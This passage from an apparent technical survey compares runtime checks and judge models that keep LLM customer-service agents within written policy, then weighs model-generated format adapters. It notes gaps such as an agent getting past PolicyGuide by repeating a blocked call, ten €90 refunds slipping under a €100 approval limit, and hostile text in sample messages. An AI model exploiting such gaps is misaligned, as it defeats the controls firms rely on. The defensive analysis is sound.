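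Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a written policy. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on 115 retail tasks, with times averaged over retail and airline tasks:

| Check | Followed the policy | Followed it and completed the task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |
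| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |

Agent-C's 100% follows from its design, as Concordat's zero did. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules, and a team with more experience of AgentSpec might have got better results from it. The same model completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%). Stronger models needed less help with ordinary customers. Without any check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93.0% of runs with these customers, but in only 23.5% of runs where customers tried to get something the policy forbade.

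Some conditions depend on the database as well as the conversation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied airline tools that carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures were silent. Adding four small checks that read the database before each change and blocked forbidden changes raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. The chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 8% to 26%. In a smaller test with GPT-5.2, the share of successful runs rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

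The same kind of check brought no benefit in a retail shop whose tools already blocked forbidden changes. Likewise, if the warehouse's software blocks shipments of unreserved goods, a separate check on the model adds little. A firm that controls its own API should therefore enforce the condition there, so that it applies to every caller. Checks around the agent are most useful when the firm can't change the service.

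### Contracts around a model call

Meyer's preconditions and postconditions can also apply to the model call itself. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks the input's types and preconditions, calls the model, and then checks the output's types and postconditions. For the warehouse, a postcondition might require every item code in the model's record to appear in the catalogue. If a check fails, the layer adds the error message to a new prompt and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

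A model may fail its postcondition on any given call, so the layer attaches a probability to the triple {P} C {Q}. A developer estimates it from *N* runs:

*P*(success) = (number of runs in which every check passes) / *N*

The layer groups the checks and multiplies the groups' success rates to simplify reporting. As with handoffs, the result is misleading if the same orders fail several checks, and Leoveanu-Condrei acknowledges that the groups may not be independent.

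The program always continues after the layer's last failed attempt, whereas a failed postcondition in Meyer's Eiffel raises an exception. The developer decides whether the program returns a safe default or the model's unverified output. The next program can't rely on the postcondition unless it also receives the result of the checks.

Repairing inputs carries the same risk as a schema with required fields. If a precondition fails because a value is missing, the layer can have a model fill in the value, using a default if necessary. The precondition then holds even though nobody has asked the customer.

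The programmer who writes the conditions is responsible for getting them right. Conditions that are too strict make the system brittle, and ones that are too loose guarantee little. Every retry requires another model call. Leoveanu-Condrei gives no measurements of how often the layer succeeds or how much time it adds.

### A second model as judge

The checks described so far need somebody to turn the policy into code. A second model can instead judge the agent against the policy as written, and it can assess things that code can't, such as whether the agent explained a fee clearly. But it can't guarantee that the agent follows the policy, because it interprets the policy afresh each time and can get it wrong. In one of Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks, one such model, DynaGuard, let the agent look up a customer's order and reveal its details before confirming who was asking. Agents checked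 by DynaGuard also completed a much smaller share of tasks than agents with no check, perhaps because it blocked legitimate calls.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that a judge reviewing only proposed changes can't catch a mistake made before any change is proposed. In telecom support, an agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer to alter a phone setting, and then verify the result. If it skips the diagnosis, it has broken the procedure without making any call that would trigger the judge. The paper proves that even an ideal judge with the power to block can keep an agent to a procedure only if it checks every point where the agent could first depart from it.

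The PolicyGuide system turns the policy into a graph of required steps before any customer arrives. Before each of the agent's replies, a verifier model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step and gives the agent instructions for what to do next. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph, so the verifier doesn't have to keep track of it. The table shows the chance that four attempts at a task all succeed, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. PolicyGuard, an earlier system, checks only proposed changes.

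| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The large gain came in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern order, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. The gain depended on the separate verifier. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, PolicyGuide scored 67.5%, while putting the graph in the agent's prompt without a verifier scored 32.5%. On retail tasks, putting the graph in the prompt was worse than using no graph (35.0% against 57.5%).

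PolicyGuide still advises more than it enforces. It intercepts only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed. It must also call a second large model before every reply. People can inspect the graph in advance, as Kang and colleagues did, but the verifier decides in each conversation whether a step is complete.

### What the agent does after a refusal

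A blocked action leaves the customer's problem unsolved. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' checks repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts because it never found a permitted plan.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds directions to each refusal. If the model tries to book a train before checking the distance, it receives the rule it broke and the exact call to make first. The software also tracks required actions that the model has not yet taken. A model that checks the distance and then stops has done nothing forbidden, but MENTOR does not let it finish until it has made the booking or reached a limit on the number of calls.

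Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with the earlier systems, using several small open models as agents. With Gemma 4 on one set of business tasks, the agent succeeded on all five attempts 51% of the time with no check, 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR. The figures for the older systems come from a rival team's test, and each has a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR could be partly due to chance. Agents without guidance often repeated blocked calls, which explains the low scores for DynaGuard and Progent.

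MENTOR's rules are exact, but some of the facts they depend on come from a model. When a tool replies in prose, a second model assigns the reply to a category such as "under 500 km", and MENTOR applies its rules to that label. Anand and colleagues found that small open models labelled replies badly unless trained for the task. If the tool returned a number in a typed field, the labelling model would be unnecessary.

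### Who checks the rule

Code enforces a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. Reddy and colleagues compared the calls their checks blocked with the correct solution to each task. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, 40 of which the agent should have made. Removing the baggage check raised the success rate. A call blocked by a faulty rule looks the same in the logs as one blocked by a good rule, so a firm has to review a sample of blocked calls by hand.

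Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces mistakes. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, it turned a guideline against pouring liquids where they could do harm into a ban on all pouring, including watering houseplants. Its rules for protecting system files covered only the files named in the examples. Newer models do better when the policy is clear. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules, and agents using those rules scored the same as agents using the hand-written ones.

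MENTOR goes further by having one model translate the manual into rules while another writes test cases from the same manual. Both revise their work until the rules and test cases agree. As Anand and colleagues acknowledge, agreement doesn't prove that the rules match the manual, and both models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. But that error would stay in a file where a person can find it, unlike a misreading during a conversation.

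Correct rules can still miss a violation that arises only from several actions together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes four types of workflow that pass every check and still break the policy, one of which is the cumulative sum. Suppose any refund above €100 needs a manager's approval, and an agent grants the same customer ten refunds of €90. Each refund is within the limit, and each may come at the end of a flawless session in which the agent confirmed the customer's identity. A protocol that restarts with every session can't add them up. The paper argues that the right repair depends on where the guarded quantity changes. Here the total changes whenever money leaves the account, so the payment system should keep the running sum and refuse the second refund, which would take the total above €100.

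## Generated adapters: having the model write the translation once

A model can write the translation between two systems' formats in advance, just as it can write the rules for an agent. It writes an adapter once, and the adapter then converts every message without the model.

The model has to work out that "temperature_celsius" in one system corresponds to "temp_f" in the other. With an adapter, it does this once for each pair of formats instead of once for each message.

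### A weather reading in two formats

Larsen and Moghaddam illustrate both methods with SAGAI-MID, their conversion software. A weather service has moved to version 2 of its API, but an old client still sends records in the version 1 format:

```json
{
  "timestamp": "2026-06-23T14:30:00Z",
  "city": "Amsterdam",
  "wind_speed_kmh": 15.3,
  "humidity_percent": 72,
  "temperature_celsius": 18.5
}
```

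Version 2 groups the fields differently, uses Fahrenheit and miles per hour, and gives the time as a Unix timestamp (the number of seconds since the start of 1970).

SAGAI-MID first compares the two schemas with ordinary code. This takes less than a millisecond and shows, for example, that the timestamp has changed from text to a whole number. A model then looks for differences in names and units, lists which old field supplies each new one, and writes a Python function from the list. The function looks roughly like this:

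```python
def convert(data):
    time = datetime.fromisoformat(data["timestamp"].replace("Z", "+00:00"))
    return {
        "location": {"name": data["city"]},
        "measurements": {
            "temp_f": data["temperature_celsius"] * 9 / 5 + 32,
            "humidity": data["humidity_percent"],
            "wind_mph": round(data["wind_speed_kmh"] * 0.621371, 2),
        },
        "recorded_at": int(time.timestamp()),
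    }
```

The function returns 65.3 °F, 72% humidity, 9.51 miles per hour and the timestamp 1782225000 for the Amsterdam reading. SAGAI-MID runs the function on a sample record, validates the result against the version 2 schema, and stores the function under a hash of each schema. The next message with the same two schemas goes straight to the stored function, which takes less than a millisecond. With direct conversion, SAGAI-MID can reuse the list of matching fields, but it still has to call the model for every message.

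### What an adapter restores

Once the model has written an adapter, the adapter always produces the same output for the same record, however busy the model's servers are. But a second request to the model may produce a different adapter.

An adapter is also much easier to test. A tester can run it on a year of old readings in seconds and learn more from each result than from a model's, because the same code converts every temperature. If that code applies a single linear formula with no special cases, and it correctly turns 0 °C into 32 °F and 100 °C into 212 °F, it will convert every other temperature correctly too, because only one straight line passes through two points. A model that converts 18.5 °C correctly might still get 18.6 °C wrong.

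A generated adapter also restores exact copying and prevents a customer's note from being treated as a command. If the developer gives the model a real message as a sample, hostile text in that message could still influence the model while it writes the program.

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured the gain in speed and cost. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write programs for 400 function-calling tasks and compared these with calling the model for every request. The median time was 4.5 milliseconds for a program and 2,004 for the model. Writing a program used 9,600 tokens and answering one request directly used 552, so the program becomes cheaper after about

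9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests.

After 1,000 requests, the direct method has used 57 times as many tokens.

An adapter's mapping can be wrong. Suppose the model had multiplied the wind speed by 0.54, which converts kilometres per hour to knots. The adapter would return 8.26 for Amsterdam every time, and the version 2 schema would accept it. Direct conversion might make this mistake only occasionally, while the adapter would make it in every message until somebody noticed. However, a constant error is easier to notice, and the firm can correct all the past readings with one calculation.

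### Farm fields and a seventeen-digit answer

Falcão and colleagues compared the two methods on 222 boundaries of real farm fields. Twelve open models had to convert them from a format based on the API of the tractor maker John Deere to GeoJSON, a standard format for map data. The dataset had four versions, which differed in what the output had to include besides the boundary. Each model attempted every record three times with each method. The best was Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, and these are its average pass@1 scores:

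| Output besides the boundary | Direct | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.997 | 0.895 |
| ID | 0.995 | 0.913 |
| ID and area in hectares | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| ID and area in acres | 0 | 0.752 |

Direct conversion was better until the task required a change of units. Most other models did far worse, and some improved when the output had to include more fields. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 directly converted 8% of the records when the output was only the boundary, but 84% when it also needed the ID and the area in hectares. In many of the boundary-only failures, the model probably copied fields that the target format had no place for.

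The scoring probably explains much of the zero for converting hectares to acres directly. The expected area in the published example is 0.24787540406938302 acres, and Falcão and colleagues mention no tolerance for rounding. In their first run on this version, every model failed with both methods, and many answers differed from the expected ones only in the late decimal places. They traced this to repeated unit conversions in their data preparation, rebuilt the dataset with a single conversion, and ran the test again. Generated code then reached 0.752, while direct conversion stayed at zero for every model.

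A program gets all seventeen digits right if it multiplies by the same factor as the script that built the dataset. A model converting directly has to do a long multiplication while it writes the answer. Farmers don't need this precision, since a millionth of an acre is smaller than a playing card. The published results don't separate near misses from large errors in the second run, so some of the direct conversions may have been badly wrong.

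The published example is inconsistent. Its input is 0.0922 hectares, which is about 0.228 acres, not 0.248. If most records had this error, no correct program could have passed, so the error is probably limited to a few records or to the printed example.

Exact matching may also have lowered the score for generated code. A program that rounds the conversion factor to 2.471 acres per hectare is accurate enough for farm use, but it fails because the later digits of its output differ from the expected answer. This might be why Llama 3 70B's score fell from 0.90 with hectares to 0.01 with acres.

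The model wrote a new program for each record, so the score of 0.752 is the share of programs that worked on a single record. It also doesn't measure the reliability of an adapter in use. A firm would generate one program, test it on many records and generate another if it failed. If each attempt has an independent 75% chance of being right, at least one of four will be right 99.6% of the time (1 − 0.25⁴). The firm needs some correct conversions to test against so it can tell which program to keep.

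### Ten conversions with a tolerance for rounding

Larsen and Moghaddam scored SAGAI-MID more leniently, accepting numbers within 0.01 of the reference answer. They tested six models from OpenAI and xAI on ten conversions, three times each. The average pass@1 was 0.77 for direct conversion and 0.83 for generated code, which did at least as well for every model. The models nearly always put the right fields in the output, with an average score of at least 0.98 out of 1. Most errors were wrong values in the right fields.

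| Conversion | Direct | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Date as text to Unix timestamp | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Weather, version 1 to version 2 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Sensor readings, Celsius to Fahrenheit | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| New names for performance measures | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| All kinds of change combined | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Readings from several sensors merged | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Each of the four others | 1.00 | 1.00 |

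The date and weather conversions account for the whole difference between the two averages, and both require a Unix timestamp. A model that writes 1782225000 directly has to count the seconds since 1970, accounting for leap years, whereas a program calls a library function. Direct conversion succeeded slightly more often than code on the sensor readings, which makes it more likely that the zero for acres came largely from the requirement for exact decimals.

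Two of the reasoning models, GPT-5 and a version of Grok 4.1 Fast, failed the sensor conversion every time, while the older GPT-4o always got it right directly. Larsen and Moghaddam suspect that the reasoning models overthink a simple formula. They wrote the reference answers by hand and acknowledge that they may have made mistakes. A model that always disagreed with a faulty reference answer would also score zero.

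Depending on the model, the first conversion between a new pair of formats took about 10 to 104 seconds on average, compared with less than a millisecond for a conventional adapter. Having the model write code took slightly longer than having it convert one message directly (49 seconds against 41), but saves time from the second message on. Many clients would time out before the first conversion finished, so it is better to generate the adapter before real traffic arrives.

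The safeguards that SAGAI-MID applies after a failed validation (a vote, then fixed rules) had mixed effects. They raised the score by 0.33 on two conversions with GPT-5.2 and lowered it by 0.33 on one with GPT-5. Each conversion was run only three times, so a change of 0.33 is a single run, and these changes could all be chance. A wrong temperature in the right field also usually passes validation, so it doesn't trigger the safeguards.

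With only ten conversions, a different sample could easily reverse a six-point gap. Later tests are encouraging but no broader. In *LLM-Driven Approach to Modeling Tool Interoperability in Automotive Domain* (2026), Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 directly converted descriptions of a vehicle's sensors and controls between two modelling languages. Both models preserved every expected element in all four conversions, and differed mainly in whether their output was valid. In *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026), models wrote analysis programs from a description of a dataset. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a laptop passed all three tasks in all three runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash failed some of them.

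*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.4 usually write valid rules for editing program code. Many of the rules can be reused, but they tend to be too specific. An adapter with the same fault would handle the sample record but fail on records that differ from it. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably make fewer errors in arithmetic.

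### Agents that negotiate a format

Agents from different firms could also agree on a format by themselves and then write the code for it. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) proposed Agora, a system that works this way. They argue that no single medium is at once versatile, cheap to run and easy to support. Natural language can express anything but needs a model to process every message, while a conventional API is cheap to run but needs a programmer to set it up. Agora uses conventional protocols for the most frequent exchanges, code written by models for less frequent ones, and natural language for the rest.

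In one demonstration, a tour company's agent asks a weather service's agent in English for the forecast for London. After several requests, the cost of the model calls adds up, and the two agents negotiate a protocol. The tour company's agent will send a location and a date, and the weather service's agent will reply with the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy. They record this in a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages and their meaning. Each agent then writes code for its own side, so later requests don't need a model to write or read the messages.

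The negotiation and coding cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in English, so the protocol paid for itself on the third use. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 services such as restaurants and taxi firms. The model calls cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone.

Every message sent under a negotiated protocol includes a hash of the protocol document and at least one address where the receiver can download the document. The receiver checks that the document matches the hash, so neither side can alter the agreement unnoticed, and no central authority has to keep a register of protocols. If the weather service goes offline, the tour company can use the same document with another weather service.

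The hash proves that both agents have the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way. "Precipitation in millimetres" could mean the day's total or the amount per hour, and each agent writes its own code from that phrase. The list of conditions also has no word for fog. If the weather service's code stops with an error on a foggy day, the agents can go back to English and resolve the problem. If the code reports fog as "cloudy" instead, there is no error to alert the tour company to the mistake.

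Agora has had limited influence so far. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) judged that proposals like it were at a very early stage and might not be widely accepted. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) takes up the idea. In its design, agents negotiate a protocol, generate code for it and save the result for later use. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) identifies only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol as letting agents develop a schema while running. Most of the other protocols fix the schema in advance.

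Agent protocols are still weakest at helping agents agree on meaning. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, examined 18 protocols and found that most handle delivery and message form well but give agents little help to clarify a request or confirm a shared reading, so developers put this work into prompts and wrapper code. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes a separate protocol layer for negotiating meaning. In its tests, resolving ambiguities against a schema was more accurate than letting agents negotiate freely. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach from Agora. It standardizes the exchange of natural-language messages, which agents translate into MCP, A2A or a firm's own APIs when necessary.

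### Who reviews the code

Nobody reviews the code in Agora's demonstrations, and Marro and colleagues present this as an advantage because it saves human effort. SAGAI-MID tests each new adapter on a sample record, which shows that the code runs but not that its values are right, so the adapter with the wrong wind conversion would pass.

Trooskens and colleagues put each program through four stages: a security scan, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison with known correct answers. Of the 400 programs, 16 failed, all at the last stage. They were valid and ran without errors, but gave wrong results. Without that comparison, 4% of the programs would have gone into service and returned wrong values every time.

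The security scan is less reliable. In a separate test, it caught 15 of 20 programs with deliberate vulnerabilities. An adapter should therefore run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, even if it passes the scan.

Reading the code helps if it is as short as the weather function, but generated programs are often harder to follow. Trooskens and colleagues measured their cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of separate paths through the code, and found an average of 23.8, compared with about 8 for code written by people. The reviewer also has to know both systems, because nothing in an adapter shows, for example, that one firm packs twelve bottles in a case and the other packs six.

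Pawlak and colleagues describe a review process that non-programmers can carry out. A wealth-management firm receives statements from many banks, each with its own layout. An administrator loads one statement from a bank, and a model writes a program to extract the accounts and holdings. The administrator checks the result and describes any errors in plain language. The model then corrects the program. A difficult layout takes two to four requests. After that, the program handles every later statement of that type without the model.

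Ordinary code then compares the stated value of each holding with other estimates, such as quantity times price. Before anything enters the client's portfolio, a person compares the sum of the holdings in each account with the total printed on the statement. The printed total is a useful check because it comes from the bank, not the model. An adapter for orders could use the warehouse's monthly invoice in the same way.

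Human review changes the economics. With Agora's figures, a protocol pays for itself on the third message. If a programmer also spends $50 worth of time checking the code, it takes about

($50 + $0.043) / $0.020 ≈ 2,500 messages.

This is still a small burden for two firms that exchange hundreds of orders a day, but it would take a supplier that sends one order a month more than 200 years.

### When an adapter goes out of date

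An adapter reflects both formats as they were when the model wrote it, and formats often change without warning. Yasmin and colleagues, cited by Pawlak and colleagues, studied 2,224 versions of web APIs and found that 87.3% of the APIs that introduced breaking changes hadn't first marked the affected operations as deprecated.

Structural changes are easier to detect. In Pawlak and colleagues' system, each program declares the columns it depends on, and the software checks that they are present before running it. The programs for bank statements first look for fixed features of the layout, such as column headings, and stop with an error if these are missing. They aren't supposed to identify rows by keywords, because a rule that treats every line containing "total" as a sum would discard lines listing shares in the energy company TotalEnergies.

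Changes of meaning are much harder to catch. If a column of costs switches from dollars to thousands of dollars, the program still runs, but its results are a thousand times too small. A model that reads every message might detect a new label or an implausible amount and adjust. Pawlak and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for reusable code, which keeps doing what it did before.

Pawlak and colleagues suggest keeping the data description that the model used to write the program and comparing it with a description of each new batch. If costs once ranged up to seven million and now stop at seven thousand, the software can warn somebody. The comparison would miss a change in what a status code means if the list of permitted values stayed the same. They haven't evaluated the idea.

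SAGAI-MID stops using a stored adapter when either schema changes. The change produces a new hash, so the software finds no matching function and has the model write a new one. This works if the schema records what changed. If the warehouse starts counting cases instead of bottles and mentions it only in a PDF, the hash stays the same and the old adapter keeps running. Even correcting a spelling mistake in a field's description changes the hash, so a new, unreviewed adapter replaces one that people had tested.

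Marro and Torr recommend that every generated adapter carry a version number and a record of how it was generated. They also want API providers to publish their changes in a machine-readable form, so that a tool can find the adapters each change affects. If the record includes the prompt, the model's name, the sample messages and the tests, a programmer can regenerate the adapter and see which outputs differ.

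A firm also has to decide what happens when an adapter fails at night. In Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous Interoperability*, the project behind the farm-field study, the conversion software has the model write an improved version if the generated code fails to run. This is convenient for a map of field boundaries, but it would be safer to hold payment messages until a person has approved the new version, since it could run without errors and still use the wrong units.

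### Exchanges too rare or too varied for an adapter

A program that uses fixed rules can't read an email about "a dozen of the blue ones". It has the same problem with documents that have a definite purpose but no common layout, such as invoices. Trooskens and colleagues tested extraction methods on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, many of them poorly scanned. Programs based on text patterns extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, compared with 80.0% for a model that read each invoice. The programs did especially badly on customer names and amounts of money, extracting about 10% and 9% correctly.

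A mixture of the two worked best. A generated program controlled the sequence of steps and called the model only to extract fields, using a fixed prompt and reply schema. This matched the model's 80.0% on key fields and got 80.4% of line items right, compared with 74.5% for the model alone. The median time per invoice fell from 6.3 to 2.7 seconds. People can test the order of steps and the error handling as ordinary code, but each extracted value can still fit the schema and be wrong.

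Direct conversion also suits data whose structure keeps changing. Fraunhofer IESE notes that a model can handle fields appearing or disappearing, while an adapter may need rewriting before it can use new optional information. If a weather station starts to send air pressure and the target format has a field for it, a model may fill it in immediately, while the old adapter will keep ignoring the pressure without raising an error.

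For a new pair of systems, it is often unclear how many messages they will exchange or how stable the formats are. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest starting with direct conversion and switching to generated code once the formats have settled. If people check the early conversions and correct the wrong ones, the firm can also use them to test the adapter.
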